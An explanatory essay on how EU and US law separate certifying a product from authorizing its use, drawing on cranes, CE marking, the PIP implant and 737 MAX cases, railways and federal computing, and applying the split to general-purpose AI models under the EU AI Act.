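# Splitting responsibility between certifying an AI model and authorizing its use

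## Certifying a product and authorizing its use as two decisions

Before a crane lifts anything on a building site, two organizations must each make a different safety decision about it. The maker decides whether the crane meets the safety rules for machinery, and declares that it does. The building firm decides whether this crane may lift this load from this patch of ground today. The maker has never seen the site and the building firm did not design the crane, so each knows things the other does not, and much of product-safety law keeps the two decisions apart. The European Union's AI Act applies the same split to artificial intelligence, where one company may train a model that thousands of other organizations use. The split works well for cranes but much less well for that kind of AI model.

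### What each decision needs

According to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2022), the manufacturer identifies the risks a product may pose, works out which legal requirements apply because of those risks, and records in a technical file how the design deals with the risks. The requirements specify the result, such as enough mechanical strength, and the manufacturer decides how to achieve it. For machinery, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires the manufacturer first to design out the danger as far as possible, then to guard against what remains, and only then to warn users about any risk that is left and tell them about any training or protective equipment they will need. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

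The maker's decision ends with that written warning, and the building firm's begins there. Every crane has some risk that good design can't remove, and the maker passes that risk to the firm along with the information needed to manage it.

The building firm bases its decision on the particular site, because the maker can foresee soft ground in general but cannot know how soft the ground is there. *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), on EUR-Lex, the EU law on equipment at work, allows employers to use only equipment that meets the product rules, so the maker's decision has to come first. The employer must then make sure that the equipment suits the job and the conditions and hazards of that workplace. For a crane, these include the nature of the ground, the danger of tipping, other cranes whose working circles overlap, and people below the load. *Planning and organising lifting operations*, from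 Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds overhead power lines, trenches and buried drains. Under the directive, open-air lifting must stop when the weather makes it dangerous. Where safety depends on how workers have installed the equipment, a competent person must inspect it again after each assembly at a new site.

Certification is a finding by the maker or an outside body that a product meets set requirements for a stated purpose. Authorization of use is a decision to allow a particular product in a particular setting, made by either an authority or the organization that will use the product.

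The evidence for certification is the product's design, calculations, tests and risk analysis, measured against written requirements. The same evidence serves for every crane of the same type, but it reflects a particular date, because the Blue Guide ties the assessment to the state of technical knowledge when the product goes on the market. Authorization needs evidence about whether the product suits the place where it will be used: the weight of the load, the ground, the crew's skill, who could get hurt, and the maker's stated limits. This evidence goes out of date quickly, so a firm has to make a new decision if it moves the crane twenty metres or the wind rises.

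Certifying a product means comparing it with a rule, while whoever authorizes its use also accepts the remaining risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Approval to Operate* defines authorization as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation.

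The two decisions can also go wrong separately. A faultless crane can tip over on soft ground, and a badly welded crane can drop its load on a well-prepared site. Careful planning of the lift would probably not have revealed the bad weld. A rule that merged the two decisions would risk leaving nobody responsible for preventing one of these failures.

### Three ways of governing use

Legislators can treat the user's decision in three ways. They can require an authority's permission before use begins, as in aviation, where an airline needs an operator's certificate from the aviation authority as well as approval of the aircraft type. They can let the user decide without permission, but require the user to meet legal standards when deciding and hold the user responsible for any breach. Or they can leave the user a free choice, as with someone who puts up a ladder at home. No safety rule governs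 the decision to climb it, but ordinary liability law still applies if the ladder falls on a neighbour.

EU law mostly governs the use of products by imposing duties, without requiring permission. According to the Blue Guide in the Official Journal of the European Union, EU product legislation creates no obligations for end-users, whether professional or private, with a small exception for private importers of recreational boats. A building firm's duties when it uses a ladder come from the separate law on health and safety at work, which binds employers. A private person using a ladder is covered by neither body of law.

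Member states may set tougher workplace rules than the EU minimum, but they may not use those rules to demand changes to a product that EU product law covers or to influence the conditions of its sale. For example, a government worried about a type of crane can tighten the rules on how firms use it, but it cannot use workplace law to reopen the maker's certification.

On a building site, "authorization" is often an internal decision, and sometimes a very informal one. Britain's *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* require every employer to ensure that a competent person plans each lift. HSE explains that for a routine lift, that person may be the crane operator or the slinger, the worker who attaches the load. Fork-lift trucks in a factory may need only one generic plan, while a lift with several cranes in tandem calls for a written plan by someone with specific expertise.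 The firm sends none of these plans to the regulator for approval. Under the EU directive, it must record the results of its inspections and keep them available to the authorities, who presumably often don't read them until something has gone wrong.

An organization can authorize its own use of a product formally or informally. In NIST's definition, a senior official of the government that runs the system makes the decision officially and explicitly accepts the risk. A slinger who looks at the load and the sky and then nods has also authorized a use. Because the word covers both cases, a claim that an organization "authorized" a product means little unless the reader knows who decided, on what evidence, and whether anyone outside the organization could check.

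There is a good case for leaving the decision to the firm, which knows the site. An inspectorate that had to approve every lift would either approve most of them with little scrutiny or bring construction to a halt, and the preamble to the directive on EUR-Lex repeats a treaty rule that such laws must not hold back small businesses. But whoever judges the lift to be safe often also loses money if it does not go ahead. The same preamble partly addresses this by stating that safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", but this does not let anyone outside the firm review the decision. Duties without a permission requirement probably work as well as they do for cranes because the firm's own workers stand near the load, engineers have long understood tipping, and a collapsed crane is hard to hide. Software often lacks all of these advantages. A program that wrongly turns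 down loan applicants harms people who are nowhere near the office, and they may never find out.

### The chain of actors for AI

An AI product usually involves more organizations than a crane, which has one maker and one firm in charge of it on a site. Suppose that a laboratory (the model developer) trains a large language model. A software firm (the system builder) builds the model into a tool that screens job applications. An employer (the deploying organization) buys the tool and uses it to sort candidates, and one candidate (the affected person) never gets an interview.

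Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes much the same chain and adds the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further, usually for a narrower field such as legal advice. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a large technology firm may train a model, build an application on it and use the application on its own staff. With open-source models, each role may belong to a different, unrelated party. Teichmann also sorts the actors by what they control. The developer controls the model's design, training data and built-in safeguards, while the deploying organization controls who uses the application, for which tasks, and whether a human checks the results. If an employer uses the application to reject a candidate, the developer cannot make sure that a person checks the decision.

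The developer and the system builder also handle different things. A model is the trained core, and a system is the working application around it. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission considers that an AI agent, a program that pursues a task with some independence, will typically count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

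The boundary between model and system is less clear than this suggests. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "AI model" in general. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance across academic papers and official documents, with 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the architecture and the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a separate filter that blocks certain answers would be part of the system, while further training that alters the parameters would change the model.

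Courts and regulators already have to deal with the difference between a model and the application built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures to the application, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model, and disclosures could not remove it.

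### Provider and deployer

The AI Act groups most of this chain into two roles, provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organization that brings an AI system or a general-purpose model to market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. It counts as the provider whether it built the product itself or had someone else build it. An organization that puts a system into service under its own name for its own use is also a provider. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity.

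The word "deployer" can mislead people who know software, where "deploying" a model often means putting it online. Under the EU AI Act, the company that does this is normally a provider, and the deployer is the hospital, bank or employer that uses the system. In the hiring example, the laboratory provides the model, the software firm provides the system, and the employer is the deployer. A model on its own has no deployer, because the definition covers only systems. Some borderline cases remain open. For example, *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a client must have over outsourced development before the client counts as the provider.

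The rejected candidate can be harmed by the system but takes no part in certifying it or authorizing its use. The Act applies to affected persons in the Union, such as this candidate, but Article 3 does not define the term.

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is in a similar position to the crane's maker. If the system is high-risk, meaning that it has a sensitive role in a regulated product or in a use that the Act lists, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Unlike older product law, the Act places duties on users, whom it calls deployers, in the same statute as the duties on providers. For the most part, deployers again have duties but do not need permission. People who use a chatbot for private purposes are exempt from these duties and can still choose freely. The amendments of July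 2026 kept that exemption and the wording of the definitions of provider and deployer, as shown in the marked-up text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments delayed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, so in December 2026 they do not yet apply.

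A general-purpose model is hard to fit into this scheme because it has no single use to certify it against. The crane's maker can work through the hazards and mark a safe load for each configuration because lifting is one kind of job. The Act describes a system's intended purpose as a use with a specific context and conditions, but it describes a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks in whatever systems it ends up in. The tasks Teichmann mentions range from writing code to giving medical advice and driving vehicles. A developer can test such a model for faults that would matter nearly anywhere, such as a tendency to produce disinformation, but it cannot list the hazards of a hospital ward or recruitment office it has never heard of. The Act accordingly applies conformity assessment to high-risk AI systems, and in that strict sense nobody certifies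 a general-purpose model. The evidence about a particular use has to come from whoever builds or uses the application, and they often know the least about how the model inside it works.

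## What a CE mark covers and what it leaves to the user

The manufacturer, rather than an authority, puts the CE mark on teddy bears, passenger lifts and tower cranes sold in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is the template that EU lawmakers use to draft rules for particular kinds of product. Under it, a manufacturer who puts the mark on a product declares that the product meets every requirement that applies to it, and takes full responsibility for that claim. The decision leaves the assessment to the manufacturer because they know the design and production process in detail.

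The European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) gives the fullest account of the procedure behind the mark. The guide is not legally binding, and the law firm Noerr, in *EU’s new Blue Guide*, criticizes the Commission for sometimes stretching legal definitions beyond the wording of the law. The guide follows the 2008 decision closely on the basic steps.

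### From legal requirement to mark

The law's essential requirements specify only results, such as adequate strength, so manufacturers usually use harmonized standards to determine how strong is strong enough. The Commission asks one of the three European standards organizations to write a standard covering certain legal requirements, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and notified bodies (the outside assessors that some products need) must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

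Manufacturers don't have to use a harmonized standard, but those that don't must show by other means that their product meets the requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, and only if the manufacturer applies the standard. Citing it in the paperwork isn't enough. Following a standard never replaces the risk assessment, so if a new design introduces a hazard the standard doesn't address, the manufacturer has to find it and deal with it.

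The risk assessment goes into the technical file, along with a description of the product, its intended use, its design and its manufacture. The manufacturer must keep the file for ten years after selling the product. If the design changes, the file has to describe every version, so that an inspector can match an older version to the right evidence.

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the manufacturer identifies the product, the laws it complies with, the standards used and any notified body involved, and states that it issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The manufacturer may affix the mark only after the conformity assessment. The European Commission calls the mark a "key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. Member states may not restrict the sale of a marked product unless they have evidence that it does not comply.

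A company that sells a product under its own name is legally the manufacturer, even if another firm designed, built and tested it. The company cannot pass its responsibility as manufacturer to a subcontractor. It must hold the documents that prove conformity and, according to the guide, must understand the product's design and construction well enough to take responsibility for them. Meeting these requirements is manageable for a supermarket that sells own-brand kettles.

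The declaration covers a product's intended use, which the manufacturer sets in the instructions and other product information, or which follows from how the product is built. The manufacturer also has to consider uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The guide's example is a professional machine tool designed for workers of average skill under an employer's supervision. If a rental company rents it to untrained consumers, the manufacturer is not responsible for the outcome, because it judged the tool safe partly on the condition that an employer would supervise its use.

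### When an outside body has to check

A notified body is an independent organization that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments where the law requires an outside check. Many products don't need an outside check. The 2008 decision sets out eight assessment procedures, called modules, and lawmakers choose among them for each kind of product according to the risk. The Commission advises them to choose the least burdensome module that is adequate.

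| Module | What the manufacturer does | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Controls design and production itself | Nothing |
| B | Submits a design or a specimen | Examines it and issues a type certificate |
| C | Keeps production in line with the approved type | Nothing |
| D | Runs a quality system for production and final inspection | Assesses the quality system |
| E | Runs a quality system for final inspection and testing only | Assesses the quality system |
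| F | Keeps production in line with the approved type | Examines every product or a statistical sample |
| G | Makes individual products or small series | Examines every product |
| H | Runs a quality system covering design, production and testing | Assesses the quality system |

Module B covers only design, so the manufacturer has to combine it with module C, D, E or F to cover production. Several modules have variants. For example, A1 adds supervised product tests to self-assessment, and H1 adds a design examination to the assessment of the quality system.

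The module letters are not in order of strictness. Under module G an outside body examines every product, while under module H it mainly examines the manufacturer's quality system and may approve that system without testing the products customers will receive. There are good reasons to allow this, since a company that designs complicated equipment often has better laboratories than any inspector, and a well-run quality system can catch faults that a one-off test would miss. But the approach relies on the manufacturer following its own quality manual.

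Whichever module applies, the manufacturer remains fully responsible for the product. The notified body must be independent and carry insurance, and if it finds that a product no longer complies, it must suspend or withdraw the certificate where necessary. It may not advise a manufacturer on design. But the manufacturer is also its client, and the European Commission describes its work as a "service to the manufacturers in an area of public interest". In the 2008 decision, the European Parliament and Council conceded that the earlier criteria for these bodies had not produced a uniformly high standard of work, and introduced common requirements. Two years later, a scandal in France showed that serious failures were still possible.

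### The PIP breast implants

Breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) carried the CE mark, with the backing of a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received them by March 2010, when French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. The company collapsed, and a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

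TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system under the medical device directive then in force. The assessment route resembled module H and came to include an examination of the design file. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP's premises between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected the business records or ordered tests on the implants. Mas told investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors.

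Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive had required of the notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a culpable failure makes them liable to those patients.

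National courts then reached different results. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because the facts established in her case did not show that TÜV Rheinland had ignored signs of a problem. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients if it culpably breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

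Under the EU court's rule, a body that never examines a manufacturer's accounts is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine them. EU device law now requires unannounced audits, which partly addresses this problem. The case also shows how narrow a certificate can be. TÜV Rheinland had examined a documented quality system and the design of an implant, but the implants in patients did not match either.

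### Checks after the sale

French inspectors caught PIP by checking products already on sale, which EU product law calls market surveillance. The national authorities that do this can demand the relevant part of the technical file, order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product, and impose penalties. The European Commission considers it inappropriate to designate these authorities as notified bodies, because they might then have to judge their own certificates. A manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must tell the authorities immediately.

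Market surveillance makes self-assessment more credible, because a manufacturer who signs a false declaration risks a recall. The size of that risk depends on the number of inspectors, and each member state decides how to organize and staff its authorities. The rules may also change, because the Commission is reviewing the CE marking framework together with the laws on standards and market surveillance, under the name "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

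Surveillance authorities judge the product in its intended use and under foreseeable conditions. EU law holds the employer, not these authorities, responsible for whether it was wise to use the product on a particular day.

### A crane under both sets of rules

Suppose a manufacturer builds a tower crane to lift goods weighing up to ten tonnes. The machinery directive, which has applied since December 2009 according to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), lists especially hazardous machines that face stricter procedures. Cranes that lift only goods are not on the list, so the manufacturer may assess the crane without an outside body, as under module A, however tall it is.

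A hoist that lifts people is on the list if they could fall more than three metres. Even then, the manufacturer may assess it without outside review if harmonized standards cover all the relevant requirements and the hoist follows them completely. Otherwise a notified body has to examine the type or approve a full quality system. So the choice to follow a standard can determine whether anyone outside the company looks at the machine before it goes on sale.

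After designing and building the crane, the manufacturer has to test it. The directive generally requires a static test at 1.25 times the maximum load and a dynamic test at 1.1 times, so this crane has to hold 12.5 tonnes at rest and move 11 tonnes safely. If the manufacturer cannot assemble the crane at its own premises, the tests have to take place where the customer will use it. The manufacturer then marks the permitted loads, writes the instructions, signs the declaration and affixes the CE mark.

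The building firm that buys the crane now has its own duties under Directive 2009/104/EC. The CE mark does not show that the crane suits the job, since a compliant ten-tonne crane is still wrong for a twelve-tonne load. Where the firm can't remove a risk entirely, it must take measures to minimize it.

The text on EUR-Lex also requires the employer to maintain equipment throughout its working life so that it continues to meet the product rules it had to satisfy when workers first received it. The manufacturer's declaration covers the crane as sold, and the employer must keep that declaration substantially true as the crane rusts and wears over perhaps twenty years. Besides the inspections after each assembly on a new site, competent persons must inspect the crane periodically if it is exposed to conditions that could cause dangerous deterioration, and again after events such as an accident,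 a modification, a storm or a long period of disuse. When the crane leaves the firm's own premises, proof of the last inspection must accompany it.

The firm must also train the operator, including on the risks of the work, and must allow only designated workers to use equipment that poses a specific risk. Its instructions must cover foreseeable abnormal situations and lessons from experience. It must also tell workers who don't use the crane about the dangers it creates for them. If the operator cannot see the whole path of the load, a competent person must guide the operator. The firm must also plan for any power failure that could release the load.

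Employers may normally lift people only with equipment provided for that purpose. In exceptional cases, they may use other equipment if they take appropriate safety measures under national rules. Someone must stay at the controls throughout, and the people being lifted must have reliable communication and a means of evacuation. The law thus lets an employer depart from a product's intended purpose, but requires the employer to supply the safeguards that the manufacturer did not design.

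The employer's duties are looser than the manufacturer's. Member states decide how inspections work and who counts as competent to do them, so an inspector who qualifies in one country may not qualify in another. The legislative tracker Parltrack records a call, after an evaluation of the EU rules, for criteria on inspections and inspectors' competence and for closer links with the machinery directive. The manufacturer has to send instructions with the crane, but Directive 2009/104/EC does not require the building firm to tell the manufacturer about problems on site.

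### Machines sold unfinished

Some manufacturers cannot certify a machine for its purpose because that purpose hasn't been decided yet. An industrial robot arm may weld car doors, stack boxes or cut meat, and the hazards depend on the tool attached to it and on the people nearby. Machinery law calls such a product partly completed machinery, meaning it is almost a machine but cannot perform a specific application by itself.

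The arm's maker does not issue a declaration of conformity or affix a CE mark under machinery law, although the arm may carry the mark under another law, such as the one on electromagnetic interference. The European Commission notes that a declaration of incorporation accompanies the arm instead. In it, the maker lists the essential requirements that the arm meets and states that nobody may put the arm into service until the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity. The maker also supplies assembly instructions, which give the conditions for building the arm into a machine safely.

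The company that builds the finished machine adds the gripper, the controls and the safety fence. It assesses the risks of the whole machine, puts the arm maker's documents in its own technical file, signs the declaration and affixes the CE mark. A new machinery regulation, due to replace the directive in January 2027, keeps this arrangement.

A general-purpose AI model closely resembles the robot arm. In the earlier hiring example, the laboratory supplies the component and the software firm gives it a purpose. Machinery law shows that a legal system can handle such a component without assuming that its maker has assessed every use. It also places the final certification at the point where the purpose first becomes clear, which seems right for a hiring tool with one stable function.

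The comparison first fails at the end of the chain. Every finished machine covered by machinery law needs a declaration and a mark, so someone has to complete the assessment that the arm's maker left open. The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a firm that builds a model into a tool for drafting advertisements may have no final certification to complete.

The assembler's limited knowledge of the model is a harder problem. The company that finishes a machine can measure the arm's reach, force and stopping distance, and put the fence outside that reach. Engineers can often calculate how the combined machine will behave from what they know about its parts. A software firm that rents access to a language model usually cannot inspect the training data or the parameters, and even if it could, nobody could reliably calculate from them how the model would rank an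 unusual CV. The firm can learn a good deal by testing the hiring tool on thousands of applications, but it cannot guard against everything the model might do. It may also find that the developer has replaced the model with a newer version. Under the Blue Guide, whoever finishes and sells a product should understand its design and be able to answer for its conformity. A software firm might be unable to do this for its product's most important component.

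It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model is unfinished in the relevant sense. An uninstalled robot arm does nothing useful, but a language model needs little more than a text box to draft a contract or discuss a rash. A chat assistant may have no professional assembler who chooses a specific application, because each user chooses one when writing a message.

The declaration of incorporation is probably the most useful part of the precedent. A model developer could sign a list of the requirements its model already meets and state the conditions under which others may safely build on it. The developer could vouch for how it collected the training data, or for the model's resistance to known attacks. It would have to leave blank the entry on whether the model judges job applicants accurately and fairly, and the software firm would then know that it had to produce that evidence itself.

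## Regimes that approve the product and its use separately

A building firm can use a CE-marked crane without asking anyone's permission, but an airline needs the aviation authority's permission to operate even an approved type of aircraft. Railways and US government computing also require a formal decision about use, but the organization using the product makes that decision. A train operator must carry out checks required by law, and in a federal agency a named official must sign the decision.

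### Aviation

In the United States, the manufacturer of an airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the design. The FAA decides which airworthiness rules apply, and the manufacturer shows that the design meets them through calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA lets selected employees of the manufacturer make many of the compliance findings on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to make them all.

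Every aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The authority in the country of registration issues it after finding that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The certificate stays valid only if the owner keeps up the maintenance.

The airline also needs an operating certificate, and most of the evidence for it concerns the airline itself. Inspectors examine its manuals, managers, maintenance arrangements and crew training. When an aircraft type is new to airline service, US rules require at least 100 hours of proving flights in addition to the tests for the type certificate, though the FAA can accept fewer. An airline that adopts a type others already fly must normally complete 50 hours for each kind of operation it plans. The FAA then lists the aircraft types, regions and kinds of flight it permits.

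Ocean crossings show why the airline's approval matters. A twin-engined airliner must normally stay within an hour's flying time, on one engine, of an airport where it could land. Before it can fly farther away, the manufacturer must show that this combination of airframe and engines is reliable enough, and the airline must separately show that its mechanics, dispatchers and crews can support such flights. Without that approval, the airline may not fly the route, even in an aircraft capable of it.

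The airline receives the manufacturer's work as maintenance instructions, a flight manual with operating limits, and a master list of equipment that may be out of order at take-off. For pilot training, a specialist group within the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), studies each new aircraft type and publishes a report on the training its pilots need. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the AEG decides how much extra training pilots of the old version must have. Airlines base their courses and manuals on the AEG's report, so they depend on what the AEG knows.

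### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff in 2020, the two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

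The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's, which changed how the nose behaved in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee (2020) explained in a fact sheet that a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. The aircraft carried two such sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on only one.

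Boeing had first described MCAS to the AEG as a function for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It later extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Around November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered an important change to MCAS and concealed it from the AEG, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 MAX Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*. In its criminal charge, the Department of Justice (2021) quoted a January 2017 email in which a Boeing employee told the AEG to "Delete MCAS" from the training report. The AEG removed every mention of MCAS, so the manuals and training materials of US airlines did not mention it either.

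Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short. It wanted a course that pilots could take on a computer instead of in a flight simulator, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. The AEG approved the short course. In the 2021 agreement that settled the charge, the Department of Justice said the AEG had based this decision on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS".

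Some people at the FAA knew about the change. JD Supra's *DOJ and Boeing Settle 737 MAX Fraud* reports the Justice Department's finding that other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider role of MCAS to FAA staff who judged airworthiness. In a June 2020 timeline of the certification, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it. It is harder to say who was to blame for the silence. Boeing admitted the facts in the settlement, but in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors had charged. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either.

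Accurate information would have let the AEG demand better training, but it might not have prevented both crashes. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a runaway nose-down command. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as that procedure advised, and still lost control. Relying on one sensor was a design fault that certification should have caught. The House committee noted that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested the certification complied with the regulations, and took this as proof that the regulations needed repair.

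In this case, the certification engineers and the AEG both depended on Boeing for their facts, and Boeing changed the software after describing it to the AEG. This undermines the common assumption that a second set of officials provides an independent check. An employer that has tested a hiring tool is in much the same position as the AEG if the developer later changes the model inside it without notice.

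Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that operates a safety-critical function without a pilot's command. The FAA also required pilots to complete simulator training before flying the MAX again.

### Railways

EU railway law divides the decisions differently. Under Article 21 of Directive (EU) 2016/797, a manufacturer or other applicant needs an authorization before placing a rail vehicle on the market. This authorization is mainly a form of certification. The applicant names one or more national networks, or parts of them, as the vehicle's area of use, and submits evidence that the vehicle meets the technical rules, that its parts work safely together, and that it is compatible with those networks. The European Union Agency for Railways decides on the application, but if the area of use is within a single member state,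 the applicant may go to the national safety authority instead. A decision is due within four months after the applicant has supplied all the information.

The authorization covers a network, but the lines within a network differ. A vehicle may be too heavy for one bridge or too wide for one platform, or its electrical equipment may disturb the devices that detect trains on one stretch of track. Article 23 therefore requires the railway undertaking, the company that runs the trains, to confirm before using a vehicle that it is authorized and registered, that it is compatible with the route, and that it fits properly into the train in which it will run.

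The company makes these checks itself for each route, and no authority has to approve them. It does need a safety certificate for its operations as a whole, and the national authority supervises how it manages safety.

A route check compares the vehicle with the line. The vehicle's authorization records its technical parameters and any conditions and restrictions on use, and a register of infrastructure provides the facts about the line. If the register is missing or incomplete, the infrastructure manager, which runs the track, must supply the information free of charge and within a reasonable time. EU workplace law doesn't give a building firm such a right to information about the ground under its crane.

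In 2014, French railways admitted that hundreds of new regional trains were too wide for about 1,300 older platforms, and that shaving the platforms back would cost some €50 million. The trains themselves were not defective. The mismatch arose because the track authority had supplied measurements from newer stations.

Route checks are fairly easy because engineers can measure the vehicle and the line in the same units, so they can compare an axle load with the strength of a bridge. An employer choosing a hiring tool can't compare a language model's test score with anything it has measured about its own applicants, and no register describes them.

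### Authorization to operate in US federal computing

US agencies have separated the two decisions for computer systems since at least 1983, when NIST's predecessor published a guideline on "certification and accreditation". NIST's Special Publication 800-37 set out the process for federal agencies in 2004. Certification meant a technical assessment of a system's security controls, such as access rules and backups, and accreditation meant a senior official's decision to let the system run.

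The 2010 revision replaced the two words with "assessment" and "authorization" and made both part of a continuing cycle of monitoring. Agencies had typically repeated the older process every three years, so even extensive documentation could be long out of date. The current revision, from 2018, keeps the newer terms. The authorization decision is usually called an authorization to operate, or ATO.

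The senior official who signs the authorization accepts the risk of running the system. The official receives a security and privacy plan, an assessor's report on which controls work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and can then approve the system, attach conditions or refuse. A system with known faults may still run if the agency needs it badly enough. It is harder to get an aircraft design approved on that basis, because a type certificate requires the design to meet the airworthiness rules or be shown to be equivalently safe.

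NIST allows a type authorization, in which one package covers a standard system that an agency installs at many sites. This avoids the work of signing a separate package for each copy. The package must state how each site must install and configure the system and what the assessors assumed about its surroundings. Staff at each site then need to check only that those conditions hold.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies a similar idea to cloud services that many agencies buy. Before it began in 2011, a cloud company could face a full security assessment from each agency. Under FedRAMP, the company goes through one assessment against common requirements, and agencies reuse the results. Since December 2022, a statute has required agencies to presume that this assessment is adequate for their own decisions about using the service.

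Each agency must still issue its own authorization. The cloud company doesn't know which records the agency will upload, who will have accounts or how staff will configure the service. The FedRAMP package therefore identifies the controls that the customer must operate, and a service's listing as "authorized" doesn't mean that the agency has those controls in place.

For AI, the larger gap is that an authorization to operate (ATO) covers security and privacy but not the accuracy of the system's output. A chatbot could summarize a disability claim wrongly while keeping every record confidential.

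### High-impact AI in federal agencies

Governments seldom require advance permission to use an AI system, though the EU AI Act does for some police uses of live biometric identification. The nearest equivalent to an ATO for AI covers the US government's own use. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, set the rules. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It excludes AI in national security systems.

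The main duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. Before using such AI, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor will not share the model or its data, the agency must test it from outside, such as by sending queries and studying the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefit, data quality and possible effects on people's rights. An agency reviewer who took no part in development comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

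After that signature, the agency must still monitor the system for changes and harm, train the staff who use it, and offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency has to stop it safely.

Vought kept this process separate from the authorization to operate (ATO). A cloud tool that ranks benefit claims may therefore need a FedRAMP package, an ATO and a signed acceptance of its AI risks, each based on different evidence.

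An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes this publication requirement as new. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer approves them.

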